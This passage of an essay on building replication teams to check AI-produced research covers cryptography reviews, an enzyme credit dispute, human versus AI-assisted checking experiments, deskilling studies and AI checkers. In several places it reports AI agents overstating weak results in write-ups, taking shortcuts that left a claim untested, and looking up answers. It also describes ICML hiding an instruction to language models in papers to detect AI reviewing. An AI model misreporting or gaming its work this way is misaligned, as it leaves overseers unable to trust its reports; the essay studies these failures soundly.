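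The group accepted Anthropic's word on one important point. It wrote that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in attacks by conventional computers on mainstream lattice systems, or in quantum attacks on lattices without the special structure. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) presented these as the group's own findings. The difference matters because a failed search is reassuring only if it was thorough, and nobody can judge that without knowing what the lab tried. The group urged labs to share their attempts, the systems that resisted attack and the effort they spent on each.

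According to Martin, no independent human mathematician had checked the proofs by 1 December. A program had verified the steps in the Lean versions, but Anthropic said that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. The group spent most of its two weeks assessing whether the result endangers systems in use, which can't be determined with a proof checker. That was a sensible priority, but it left open whether the formal statements match the papers, and the group called its assessment an initial one.

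Writing for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the papers contained no practical attack. Ryan added a third standard, FN-DSA, to those that might be affected, and wrote that experts should reassess the strength of all three, which would take weeks or months. The review group recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, but Ryan told people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

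The public part went less smoothly. Rumours had been spreading for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older and widely used form of encryption. During that time the group's website appeared, with a list of famous cryptographers and a link marked "Forthcoming statement". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises the group but points out the irony that announcing a body meant to give calm advice made people more alarmed. This is a modest argument for a standing team, because a new statement would have looked much less like an emergency if the group had already been publishing routine assessments.

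The review also covered only what Anthropic had shared. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that separate, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic led the US National Security Agency to urge a faster move to new encryption. Keeping a dangerous result secret may be right, but it leaves the public without an outside assessment of that result.

### The enzyme dispute

No comparable panel appears to have formed to check Anthropic's enzyme system. The main challenge is still the claim from Copenhagen that the finding matched unpublished work the team there had shared with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university, raised the challenge but didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided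 the search more than the company suggested. In its denial, Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to the New York Times story that The Irish Times reprinted.

The dispute mixes up several questions that need different records. Dated files from Copenhagen could show who found the system first. It is harder to establish whether Claude had learned about it from the Copenhagen team, because Anthropic holds the training data and the access logs. An outsider could ask the same version of the model about such systems without letting it search the database. If the model described this one, that would be strong evidence of a leak, but failure to describe it would only partly clear Anthropic, since a model might be influenced by something it can't reproduce.

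Mestre's suspicion about human guidance is the easiest to test. Anthropic published the messages its researcher sent during the AES work, including the spelling mistakes. They show that Claude worked for days without help, but that the researcher twice stopped it from settling for something easier. An outsider could read the equivalent record for the enzyme search and count the hints. Repeating the search is a poor way to reproduce the original analysis, but it would help test whether guidance was necessary. If several new runs with the same brief and no human messages found the system, the original wouldn't have needed guidance. This wouldn't rule out a leak, because a model that had learned the answer from Copenhagen would presumably find it every time.

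The only public accounts so far are one side's recollection and the other side's denial. Whether Claude or a Copenhagen scientist saw the system first doesn't affect what the enzyme does.

### Two tests of AI research agents

Two studies tested AI agents on research problems that people had already answered. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both.

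Unpublished questions are a good way to stop a model from remembering the answer. The original authors also know where the difficulties lie, so they can spot a shortcut that a general reviewer would miss. They may favour their own approach, though, so a team copying this design would do better to mix human and AI reports without labels. Two questions are too few to show how often such work fails. By the Wilson method used earlier for random samples, two rejections out of two are consistent with a true rejection rate as low as 34 percent. The study does show that a model can run the experiments successfully and still produce an unsound result.

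In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) described asking two models to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent human one they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

Epoch could see the exaggeration because it already knew how much improvement was possible. A reviewer who had only a model's write-up might well have accepted it. This supports a basic assumption behind replication teams, that someone has to measure the result again instead of judging the paper's description of it. The models tested are no longer their makers' newest, and two later ones did better without fully solving the task. But the later models had already been exposed to the human method, so their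 scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. Each such problem may work only until its answer gets into the training data, so a team that used these tests would need a steady supply of new ones.

### What a standing team would need

In the cryptography reviews, the checkers saw the work before the public did and knew enough to assess it quickly. A standing team would need both early access and expertise. Both depended on the lab's cooperation, since Anthropic chose when to share its results and with whom. A team could agree on written terms with a lab beforehand, including a set number of weeks to review each finding and the right to publish its verdict even if the lab disagrees. Just before the group's first assessment, Otto reported that the group's website didn't explain how it chose cases, how it would publish or whether it had any formal authority.

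HAWK's designers had a strong motive to find a mistake, but most findings don't threaten anyone so directly. The Copenhagen scientists had a reason to dispute who deserved credit for the enzyme system, but no reason to question whether its repeats and RNAs were real, so someone would have to be paid to check that.

None of these reviews tested what would happen if an invited panel told a lab that it was wrong. HAWK's designers confirmed Anthropic's attack. The review group agreed with Anthropic's paper that the lattice attack was impractical. The clear rejections came from studies that researchers had designed themselves to test the models. The review group may be willing to publish bad news about a lab, but it had none to report in its first assessment.

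The arrangement would also be hard to expand. Twenty-one prominent cryptographers could make time for a possible threat to the world's encryption, but they probably wouldn't do it every week. The AES result took two people nearly a month to check, so a pair could check about 12 such results a year. Anthropic predicts that studying and validating AI results may become the bottleneck in cryptography research.

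The reviews also had no scheduled second stage. Checking the formal statements and watching for versions of the lattice attack that need less computation will take longer than two weeks, and nobody has publicly committed to doing both and reporting by a set date. A standing team could set that date in its first assessment and keep paying people until the work was done. It would also need laboratories, because proofs, code and calculation could settle everything the cryptographers checked but wouldn't be enough for a finding about an enzyme.

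## Staffing the teams with people who can work without AI

The main reason to want people on a replication team who can reach a verdict without AI is that a mistake the team shares with its AI models could decide a close case. The lattice review was not close, so a mistake that the cryptographers shared with their models would hardly have mattered.

### What "unassisted" could mean

The strictest rule bans AI at every stage, from reading the paper to writing the report. It gives the cleanest comparison, because no model has influenced which errors the checker finds or dismisses, but it is also the slowest. The research group METR (2026) paid software developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Among those who had also taken part in its earlier study, AI cut the time per task by 18 percent, so working without it took about 22 percent longer,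 with a wide interval from 8 percent less time to 61 percent more. METR thinks the true difference was larger, because 30 to 50 percent of developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

Under a looser rule, only the first pass has to be unassisted. The checker reads the paper and the code, writes down doubts and a provisional verdict, and files them before opening any AI tool, so that the tool's output can't influence them. An assisted pass follows, and the report includes the findings from each pass. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how doctors use AI, Sánchez (2026) similarly recommends that doctors form hypotheses first and then treat the model's answer as one more piece of evidence. Sánchez presents this framework as untested, but cites experiments in which people reading medical scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.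 The extra pass takes time, but a team could cap it at a day or two.

Under the loosest rule, staff must be able to work without AI, although they normally use it. This requires little beyond tests and practice time. Someone who could do the analysis alone is more likely to notice when a model's analysis looks odd, and can keep working if a lab withdraws access to its model. But if a capable checker simply accepts an AI summary when busy, the check isn't independent.

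For most findings, doing the first pass without AI seems like the best tradeoff. The team could ban AI entirely in a small random share of its checks, to see whether using AI changes its verdicts.

Whichever rule it chooses, the team has to list the excluded tools, because search engines now answer with AI-written text and code editors complete programmers' lines. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that a test allowing ordinary web search measures a different ability from one allowing no sources. The team might sensibly permit a statistics package, a library database and plain search results, and exclude anything that generates text, code or a verdict.

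A promise to follow the list isn't enough. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two reviewing policies, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited use. It didn't assign the no-AI policy to anyone who strongly preferred the other. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 506 reviewers still broke the no-AI rule, in 795 reviews. The organisers had hidden an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. This method catches only people who give a model the whole file and paste in its answer, so there were presumably more violations. For its strictest checks, a replication team would do better to provide offline computers in a room without phones, which would also protect unpublished findings.

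ICML's *LLM Policy* also describes randomly assigning some reviewers to a policy to compare the outcomes. Replication teams should do the same, because there is very little evidence on how AI affects the people checking a paper.

### The experiment with 103 teams

The best evidence so far comes from a randomised experiment that Brodeur and colleagues published in June 2026. At seven one-day events in 2024, they put 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams of about three. They randomly assigned 33 teams to work without AI, 35 to use ChatGPT however they liked, and 35 to carry out ChatGPT's instructions.

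Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two new robustness tests. Every event included two papers with errors that the organisers had found earlier and kept secret. They counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claims, for example by distorting one of the main variables.

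| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Teams that ran at least one good test | 94% | 94% | 57% |

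The human-only and AI-assisted teams performed about equally well on everything except major errors. Members of the assisted teams later said in focus groups that ChatGPT had sped them up, but the recorded times show no gain.

The difference in major errors was about one per team, and it is less certain than it looks in the table. It was barely statistically significant in the simple comparison (p = 0.049), though it was clearer after adjustment for factors such as the teams' seniority and software (p = 0.006). Human-only teams varied so much that a few very successful ones may account for much of their lead, and those using the statistics package Stata found significantly more major errors than everyone else. Human-only and assisted teams didn't differ significantly in the share of known errors they missed. The published regression implies that human-only teams missed about 78 percent, assisted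 teams 82 percent and AI-led teams 93 percent.

The figures for AI-led teams mainly reflect an old model used in an awkward way. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and their members weren't allowed to read the paper or look at its data and code. They had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could run code on their own computers only when ChatGPT failed to run it. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37 percent a lower bound. Researchers have since had newer models redo published analyses autonomously, and this experiment can't show how well a current agent would do.

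The study's participants were unpaid volunteers who became co-authors whatever their team achieved, and a team could leave once it thought it had finished. Volunteers who wanted to leave early may have relied on ChatGPT more than a salaried checker would.

The organisers also trusted teams to follow the rules. Assisted and AI-led teams handed in their ChatGPT transcripts, but the organisers couldn't have detected a human-only team using a chatbot on a phone. Such cheating would probably have made the groups more alike, so it can't easily explain the gap in major errors. If AI-led teams broke the rules by looking at the code, they would have done better than they otherwise could, and the 37 percent figure for that method would be too high.

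Divided attention may explain the gap. A person with an assistant spends part of the day reading its answers instead of reading the code line by line, and may miss that the code leaves out a control variable the paper mentions. In the regression analysis, assisted teams found fewer errors of this kind, though the difference wasn't quite significant. Effort may also explain the gap, since everyone knew which group they were in and good programmers may have tried harder when the result would reflect on them alone. Under either explanation, a replication team would gain from working without AI, at least until the novelty wore off. The experiment gives no reason to ban AI from rerunning code, so a team short of time should spend its unassisted hours looking for serious errors.

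### Who the team needs

The enzyme system from Anthropic's search needs at least five kinds of work, though one person might do two of them.

| Role | Work on the enzyme finding | Likely recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Judges whether the system is new and which controls are missing | Paid panel, secondment or retired specialist |
| Statistician | Works out how often such repeats would appear by chance | Permanent staff |
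| Programmer | Reads the agents' code and logs and reruns the analysis | Permanent staff |
| Bench scientist | Infects fresh bacteria and measures the RNA | Permanent staff or secondment |
| Adjudicator | Rules on each objection after reading Anthropic's reply | Senior scientist with no part in the attack |

The domain expert and the statistician have the most reason to begin without AI, because they must notice what a paper leaves out, and a fluent summary can make the paper seem complete. The programmer can let a model rerun the analysis but should personally read the code that selects which genomes to count. The adjudicator will sometimes have to choose between a colleague's objection and a model's rebuttal, and needs enough skill to follow both.

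Permanent staff can keep the records, learn from earlier mistakes and answer for late reports. They also lose touch with current research, so the team needs people seconded from universities for a year or two. Those people will go back to a field that may include researchers they criticised, so they would want a guaranteed post before signing anything hostile. For rare expertise, the team can use paid panels. No team could keep 21 cryptographers busy, but it could pay them a retainer to be available within a week.

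Retired specialists are obvious recruits because they learned their work before AI existed and have no promotion to lose, but studies of peer reviewers don't suggest that age or seniority makes people better at checking research. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a grant didn't predict better reviews. Reviewers less than ten years out of training did somewhat better in the simplest comparison. All the characteristics together predicted quality only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52 or 0.53. The paper also describes a study of radiology reviewers whose ratings fell with age, most sharply around 60.

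An editor's rating of a review doesn't measure how many errors the review found, and a retired reviewer may simply have been less enthusiastic about the job. Still, a team would be unwise to hire on reputation. Junior scientists may be good at narrower tasks. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained juniors with an online checklist were better than journals' usual process at spotting missing information in clinical trial reports. Missing details are easier to find than bad designs, so this supports hiring juniors for routine work more than for leading attempts to refute a finding.

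It may be hard to find people who will do the work without AI. After METR cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, it had trouble recruiting developers willing to do half their tasks without AI, and one who did join finished none of those tasks. METR attributes this more to developers' growing expectations of AI than to the lower pay. Another developer compared doing too much work the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

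Young scientists have another reason to hesitate, because two years of slower work could leave them with fewer publications than their rivals. A team could offer named authorship of every report, including those that find nothing wrong, and promote people for accuracy instead of the number of findings they overturn. Universities would also have to count those reports when hiring, which the team can't arrange alone.

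### What goes wrong with volunteers

Volunteers can replicate papers at the Institute for Replication's one-day events, but their work easily goes unfinished. In *Replication Games*, a participant describes signing up for two of these events. For the first, the organisers matched the participant with a team that planned to use software the participant didn't know. The team still hadn't chosen a paper as the day approached, so the participant dropped out, having already spent money on the trip.

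At the second event, one of the participant's teammates arrived very well prepared, one hadn't prepared at all, one had joined too late to prepare and one didn't come. Halfway through the day, an organiser told the group that another group a few metres away had the same paper by mistake. The organisers had noticed hours earlier but let both groups continue, hoping they would take different approaches. Both groups had changed the analysis in exactly the same way. Afterwards, the participant received no message about what to do next, and someone from another group admitted to dreading finishing the report.

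The participant blames the incentives. Strangers who may never meet again do unpaid work, share any credit, and have little reason to cover for a colleague who disappears. One suggested remedy is a prestigious event open only to people who have completed good replications, though the participant worries that this might encourage some to discredit famous papers unfairly. An organiser replied that much of the criticism was true and described a trial of follow-up meetings about a week after each event.

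Two events are a small sample, as the participant says, and the institute has published many successful checks. For a standing team, the account mainly supports giving each report one salaried owner with a deadline, and paying outside specialists when they deliver. The duplicated paper also suggests giving two groups different starting points when they check the same finding separately, because people with similar training may well try the same thing.

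### Testing the skill

Since credentials predict so little, a team has to test its recruits. One method is to plant errors in a paper and count how many the recruit finds. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers planted ten errors in each of five neurology papers. They chose papers from 2004 to 2007 so the trainee doctors taking part were unlikely to have read them.

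Planted errors can be more obvious than natural ones. Brodeur and colleagues made their test more realistic by using real mistakes that they had already found but not disclosed. A replication team would accumulate such mistakes in its ordinary work and could hold a few back for a short time if nobody was about to rely on the paper. The pass mark also has to be realistic. If human-only teams of three missed about 78 percent of known errors in a day, hardly any applicant would reach a pass mark of 80 percent.

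A single test gives only a rough estimate of a person's skill. A checker who finds 12 of 20 errors has a success rate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 39 to 78 percent. The team should therefore combine a year of results before judging anyone. The tests should also include some sound papers to catch false alarms. An adjudicator has to examine each apparent false alarm, because some will be real errors that nobody planted.

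People may also work more carefully when they know they're being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), a crime laboratory, slips test samples into its ordinary work so that analysts can't tell them from real cases. Its analysts completed 901 such samples between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests. The laboratory can do this because case managers act as intermediaries between the analysts and the people who request the tests, which *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls a precondition for blind testing. In its firearms section, the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) also has a second analyst examine the evidence without knowing what the first found.

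A fake finding is harder to disguise than a blood sample because it needs authors, data files and answers to questions, and a suspicious checker can search for the preprint. The team could borrow the idea of a case manager and have a coordinator handle all contact with authors. The coordinator could then supply answers for invented papers as well as real ones. Staff would have to agree to the practice in advance, and the coordinator would need to stop any report on a test paper from being published.

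This tests unassisted skill only if candidates check some papers without AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) shows why the team can't infer unassisted skill from assisted performance. Among 97 people playing a game with discs, those who did better with AI help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). After the unassisted rounds, people who had earlier had AI help also rated their own success higher than those who had never had it, although they hadn't reliably played better. Checkers' own ratings of their unassisted skill may therefore be unreliable.

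Trattner proposes measuring how AI-assisted practice affects people's later ability to verify claims. In an invented example, a team randomly assigns trainees to practise for three months in one of three ways. Some see the AI's verdict first, others see the evidence and must record a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, and the rest practise without AI. A month later, everyone checks new papers unassisted. If the verdict-first trainees find 40 percent of the errors and those who practised without AI find 50 percent, Trattner calls the difference of −10 percentage points the *epistemic transfer effect*.

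Suppose the team also gives some randomly chosen verdict-first trainees their AI back for a test, and they find 65 percent while the rest find 40 percent. The 25-point difference is the *tool-removal cost*. It measures how much the tool helps trainees during the test, not how much skill they have lost. A team that mistook it for lost skill might ban a tool that helps trainees without weakening their skills.

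The skill also needs upkeep. In a randomised trial at the medical journal BMJ, reviewers who had received training found more major errors than those who hadn't, but according to a summary on the website of the science publishing group ASAPbio, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, which an adversarial team should watch for. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded only that it may slightly improve error detection. A single induction course is therefore unlikely to be enough. A team could spend one day every fortnight checking real papers without AI, go through the errors it missed, and use the blind tests to see whether this works.

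### Does using AI weaken the skill?

The strongest recent evidence that using AI weakens people's ability to work without it comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, some participants could use GPT-5 while solving 11 fraction problems, then lost access without warning for three more. They solved 71 percent of those three, compared with 77 percent for participants who had never had the AI. An earlier version of the experiment found a bigger gap, 57 against 74 percent, but its exclusion rules may have kept weaker participants in the AI group. The harm was concentrated among people who said they had asked the AI for answers directly, but participants chose how to use it, so this comparison was not randomised.

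These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and involved online volunteers with nothing at stake, so they may have measured a brief loss of practice or patience more than a lasting loss of skill. Studies of learning have also had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one experiment in which software engineers who learned a new tool with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz, and another in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores, with most of the gain lasting a week.

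Medicine has the closest evidence on established experts, and it is mixed. In a Polish study that both Trattner and Sánchez discuss, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards, though other things may have changed over the same period. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after. That difference could easily be chance, but the confidence interval also includes a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding one.

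Together, the studies give more reason to worry about people still learning a skill than about experts who already have it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that how people use AI matters as well as whether they have it. A team should therefore give its junior members more unassisted practice than its senior ones, and teach them to ask a model for a hint before asking for the answer.

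### Will people soon be too slow or too weak?

One objection is that this effort preserves a skill that is becoming useless. People working without AI could never keep up with releases like OpenAI's 722 papers. They may also be worse judges. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74 percent with their usual resources and 76 percent with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. This was a single trial on written cases, but GPT-4 is an early model by current standards. When a human checker disagrees with a much better system, the human will usually be wrong.

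The usual reply is that people are worth keeping because they make different errors from AI. A person who catches only 30 percent of mistakes is still valuable if the AI checkers missed most of those, but adds almost nothing if the AI checkers had already caught them all. This answers the complaint that people are weak checkers better than the complaint that they are slow. The team can only deal with slowness by giving people a small sample of findings and the passages where judgement matters most, such as the formal statement of a machine-checked proof.

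But nobody seems to have measured how different the errors are. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, assisted teams found fewer major errors than human-only teams and slightly more minor ones. This suggests a difference, though the gap in minor errors could be chance. Some overlap seems likely, because models learned from textbooks and papers that people wrote, and people now learn partly from models. Even without help from AI, the two groups at the Replication Games made identical changes to an analysis.

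The team could test whether its unassisted staff find enough errors to justify their cost. Each quarter, it could give the same papers with known errors to these staff and to the best available AI checker, then count the errors that only the staff found. Suppose the papers contain 40 errors, the AI finds 30, and the staff find 14, including 6 that the AI missed. The staff have raised the total from 30 to 36, and the team can compare those 6 extra errors with the cost of finding them. If the staff find almost no extra errors for a year, natural or planted, the team should stop paying for unassisted desk work and spend the money on its laboratory.

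## What AI checkers can and cannot take over

AI may soon make unassisted desk checks poor value for finding the kinds of mistake that researchers already know how to describe. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, catalogued the errors that a public policy evaluation can contain, then measured what share of known errors various AI checkers detect. The best models found around 30 percent in early 2025 and five in six by February 2026. In July, one model found 99 percent. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year.

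Human reviewers don't set a high standard for AI checkers to beat. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had inserted.

The 99 percent figure applies to papers with a single known error. Detection falls when a paper contains several errors, as bad papers usually do. The models' confidence scores are also too unreliable to show when a person should check. A test built from known errors can't include errors nobody has recognised yet.

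Even so, AI can check papers on a scale that people can't match. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI checker over 1,000 policy papers that AI had written for their project. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist's report that every paper had errors and 842 had at least one severe error. If the checker was wrong about half of those 842, about 42 percent of the papers would still contain a severe error.

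### The workflow that checked 4,452 economics articles

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, cover far more published articles than any of the human replication projects. They downloaded every available replication package, meaning the data and code that authors publish with an article, for work since 2000 in five leading economics journals. A language model then works through each package:

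1. It runs the original calculations and flags any discrepancy with the published findings.
2. It removes small amounts of data and recalculates, to see how sensitive the results are.
3. It looks for a better way to do the same calculation, such as an exact formula in place of an approximation. In 496 articles this made a calculation more than ten times faster at similar or greater accuracy.
4. It suggests extensions that keep the article's own goals and assumptions, which it managed for 923 articles.

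The first step flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 percent). The paper's abstract and introduction don't define a discrepancy, separate serious ones from trivial ones, or report how often a person confirmed a flag. So the 78 percent isn't an error rate. A flag might mean that the main result has the wrong sign, or that a number in an appendix differs in the third decimal place. It might also be a mistake by the workflow, since Schwartz and colleagues describe the reproduction step partly as a test of whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly.

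Quite good research can still produce this count. If an article and its appendix contain 150 numbers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of not matching, 78 percent of such articles will have at least one mismatch. The count may look so much worse than the Institute for Replication's 85 percent success rate because that rate is a share of results, while the count is of articles with at least one flag.

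A replication team could estimate how many of the 3,460 flagged articles are seriously wrong by having people examine a random sample of 200. If they found a serious error in 10, the 95 percent Wilson interval would run from about 3 to 9 percent, which implies between 95 and 310 seriously wrong articles among those flagged. The team should also examine some unflagged articles to learn what the workflow misses.

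The sensitivity results need similar care. Schwartz and colleagues applied this test to 1,908 articles, and in 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent. A change that large would be alarming in an article's main result, but it can be unimportant when the estimates are small. For example, a move from 0.1 to 0.25 is a 150 percent change, even if both values are close to zero for practical purposes.

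Rerunning a study's original code can repeat its coding errors. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) built a system that avoids this. Its agents write their own analysis from the original data and a description of the methods, without seeing the code, results or paper. The system then traces each mismatch to its likely cause. This approach raises more false alarms when the methods section is vague.

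Missing files will probably limit automated checking in many fields more than the models' abilities will. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an automated workflow that succeeded on 87 percent of 92 political science studies and failed on the rest because their replication materials were incomplete. SCORE's researchers couldn't find data for most of the papers they examined.

### Rebuilding an experiment from the paper

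Many findings come without usable code, so the checker has to rebuild the experiment. Falck and colleagues built Replica, a set of 310 such tasks, from 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science. For each task, they blanked out one results figure. An agent gets the rest of the paper, 60 minutes and a seventh of a powerful graphics chip, and has to produce the missing figure by running its own experiment, scaled down if necessary.

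They also trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of the tasks. It is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, which writes the code. Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73 percent of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those. It beat both on 60 percent of the 68 tasks from other sciences, which were not part of its training.

GPT-5.5 also judged the attempts, following a marking guide that another model had written for each task. When people ranked some of the same attempts, the rank correlation between their rankings and the judge's was 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between two people was only slightly higher, at 0.30. Falck and colleagues had chosen these tasks because two versions of the AI judge disagreed about them, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks. People preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 cases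 in which the judge had given it a large lead.

Falck and colleagues also found that other agents took shortcuts. One task concerned an AI system that learns skills while exploring and then uses them on new problems. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library containing the necessary skills, so it never tested the claim. Someone who saw only the finished figure could have missed this.

Faraday's more basic limitation as an adversarial checker is that its training rewarded it for matching the original figure and supporting the paper's claim, as well as for sound experiments and honesty. An agent that correctly showed a claim to be false might earn a lower reward. A replication team would need to train or test agents on a mixture of true and false claims and reward them for telling the two apart.

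In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) give the best reason not to trust a failed AI replication. They asked AI agents to rebuild 93 published experiments in specialised simulation software, in fields from antennas and optics to chemistry and robotics. To prevent faked results, they deleted each agent's output, reran its code from scratch and scored only the new output. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 experiments, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent.

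Experts had already completed every task, so a team that took GPT-6 Astra's failures as evidence against the papers would have wrongly failed 80 claims. The test is strict, because a full reproduction requires more than 90 percent of the marks. The same agent earned 59 percent on average. It earned 73 percent of the marks for setting up the model, 69 percent for running it and 53 percent for showing that the output supported the claim, which is the stage that matters most to a checker. A successful AI replication that someone else can rerun is therefore useful evidence, while a failed one is mostly useful for deciding what a person should check.

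### When 936 agents reviewed one another

In a study that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026, 35 human-run laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, shared them on a server, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so an agent could check any result by running code. This makes the setting much easier than biology.

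The agents were reliable when they ran or read the code. When the journal's AI referees stopped working because credit had run out, the AI editor read the code of three waiting submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own study, discovered that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy dropped from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

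AI referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation, so their objections did almost nothing to separate the bad drafts from the good ones. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each, so an editor could easily have collected many reviews that provided very little information.

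One agent turned 276 of the criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms labelled major, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 labelled minor. A team that tested only the major criticisms would have missed nearly a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion. With little effort, a replication team could require every AI objection to a computational finding to come with a test that can show whether the objection matters.

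The agents were poor at interpreting results. In 68 percent of 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as if they were a scientific result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance. The experiment supports using agents to check numbers against files and code against claims, but gives little reason to let them decide what a result means.

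### When two checkers miss the same error

Adding a second AI checker helps less than it seems to if both tend to miss the same things. Suppose each checker misses a share q of errors, and the correlation between their misses is r. When r is 0, knowing what one checker missed gives no clue about the other. When r is 1, both miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is:

q² + r × q(1 − q)

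If q is 20 percent and there are 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 200. If r is 0, the second catches 160 of those, leaving 40, or 4 percent of the original 1,000, that both miss. If r is 0.5, the second catches 80, leaving 120, or 12 percent.

The same arithmetic shows when a person would be more useful than another AI as the second checker. In the table, the first checker is an AI that misses 20 percent of errors, and the second checker varies. The figures are illustrative, except for the 78 percent, which is roughly the share of known errors that human-only teams missed in the one-day experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. When the two checkers have different miss rates, q₁ and q₂, the formula becomes q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

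| Second checker | Share it misses | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar AI | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Less similar AI | 20% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Good human checker | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| Good human checker | 50% | 0.1 | 12% |
| Weak human checker | 78% | 0 | 16% |

The good human checker is a better choice than the similar AI if the error correlation stays below 0.1. The weak human checker is worse than either AI, even with independent errors.

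Several groups have measured how much AI models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. The 60 percent describes which wrong answer the models choose after both have gone wrong, not how often both go wrong, so it isn't r. It still matters for checking, since a model that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct. Models used as judges in the study also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

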